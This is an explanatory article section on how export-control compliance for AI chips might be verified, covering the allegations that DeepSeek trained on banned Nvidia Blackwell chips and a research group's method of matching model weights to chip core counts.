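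The IAEA failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s partly because its early inspections concentrated on individual facilities. Similarly, checking every chip a company declares won't uncover a data centre it has kept secret. Avellar and Grunewald recount how, after the failure in Iraq, the agency began to assess all the available information about a country.

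### The allegations against DeepSeek

American officials have accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of training models on Nvidia chips that US rules bar from export to China. An investigation by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reached this conclusion and helped prompt the Chip Security Act. In 2025 authorities in Singapore charged three men with fraud, reportedly because of evidence that chips were going from Singapore to DeepSeek. The charges don't prove that the men committed fraud, and evidence that chips were shipped to DeepSeek doesn't show which models were trained on them.

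A senior Trump administration official made a more specific allegation on 23 February 2026, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips. The official thought the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia. The Straits Times' *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* reports that the official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Outsiders could not examine the basis for the official's judgement, as in the dispute over North Korea's missile engine.

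Nvidia declined to comment on the allegation, and DeepSeek did not respond. Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said the ministry was not aware of the circumstances, according to The Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*.

The first public technical evidence came in November from Unemployment Labs, a non-profit research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue. It relies on traces that a model's random starting values leave in its trained weights. Software generates these values from a seed and divides the work among a chip's processor cores, so the same seed can produce a different arrangement of values on a chip with a different number of cores. Among Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300 have 148 cores, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152.

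DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and layouts for ones that reproduced the traces. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched the 148-core chips and DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched the 152-core chips, while the earlier DeepSeek-V3 matched Hopper. Models from Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group showed a similar change during 2026.

In a search that large, chance alone should produce a best match of about 8 sigma, where sigma measures how far a result exceeds ordinary random variation. The strongest evidence for each of the six Blackwell models was between 49 and 1,385 sigma, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, though with so few cases the true error rate could still be as high as 12%, at 95% confidence. Repeating the test on physical Blackwell chips confirmed the match for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

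A model's starting values show which type of chip generated them, but not necessarily which chips did the training. A company could generate them on one Blackwell machine and then train on thousands of other chips. That would be odd, so the match is still good evidence that DeepSeek trained on Blackwell. Specially configured AMD chips could leave the same pattern, but DePue ruled them out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and considers them very unlikely for the other five models.

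The official had predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of its use of American chips. If DeepSeek tried, it missed this one. Now that the method is public, other developers can avoid leaving the trace by generating the starting values on different hardware. The absence of the trace from future models will therefore be weaker evidence about which chips were used to train them.

The match doesn't help decide between Inner Mongolia and Malaysia, because a Blackwell chip produces the same starting values in both places, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. Mahadik (2026), in *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models*, points out that Chinese companies are known to use computing remotely in countries such as Malaysia, where Nvidia was allowed to export Blackwell chips. The technical evidence therefore supports the official's claim about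 the chips, but the claim about Inner Mongolia still depends on an unnamed source. The weights also can't show whether anyone broke export law.

### Can a model's quality reveal its chips?

A developer can make up for slower chips by using more of them or training for longer, so a very capable model doesn't prove that its developer had the best chips. If a Blackwell chip trains 2.5 times as fast as a Hopper chip, a job that takes 2,500 Blackwell chips 75 days would take 2,500 Hopper chips about 188 days, or 6,250 Hopper chips 75 days. All three training runs could produce equally good models.

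Better methods can also replace hardware. If a second developer needs only 40% as much computing to reach the same quality, it can train its model with 2,500 Hopper chips in 75 days. Z.ai claims that GLM-5.3-Flash outperforms GLM-5.2, which has twice as many parameters, so efficiency can change a lot even within one company. Distillation can also raise a student model's quality without its developer having to repeat the teacher's training.

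Unemployment Labs' findings give little support to the idea that only Blackwell chips can produce competitive models. Among the models it could read, the newest from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched Hopper. This doesn't show whether their chips were restricted, because the method can't distinguish between the H800, H100 and H200, which US rules have treated differently.

A model's size and training data are more informative than its quality. Unemployment Labs estimates the computing used as:

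computing ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each token. Dividing the training compute by a chip's effective speed and the length of the training run gives an estimated number of chips. For DeepSeek-V3, the estimate is 2,000 to 2,500 chips, and DeepSeek disclosed 2,048. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the full range is 250 to 4,500 Blackwell chips. An estimate that wide can rule out a claim to have used 50 chips, but it can't identify which data centre trained the model.
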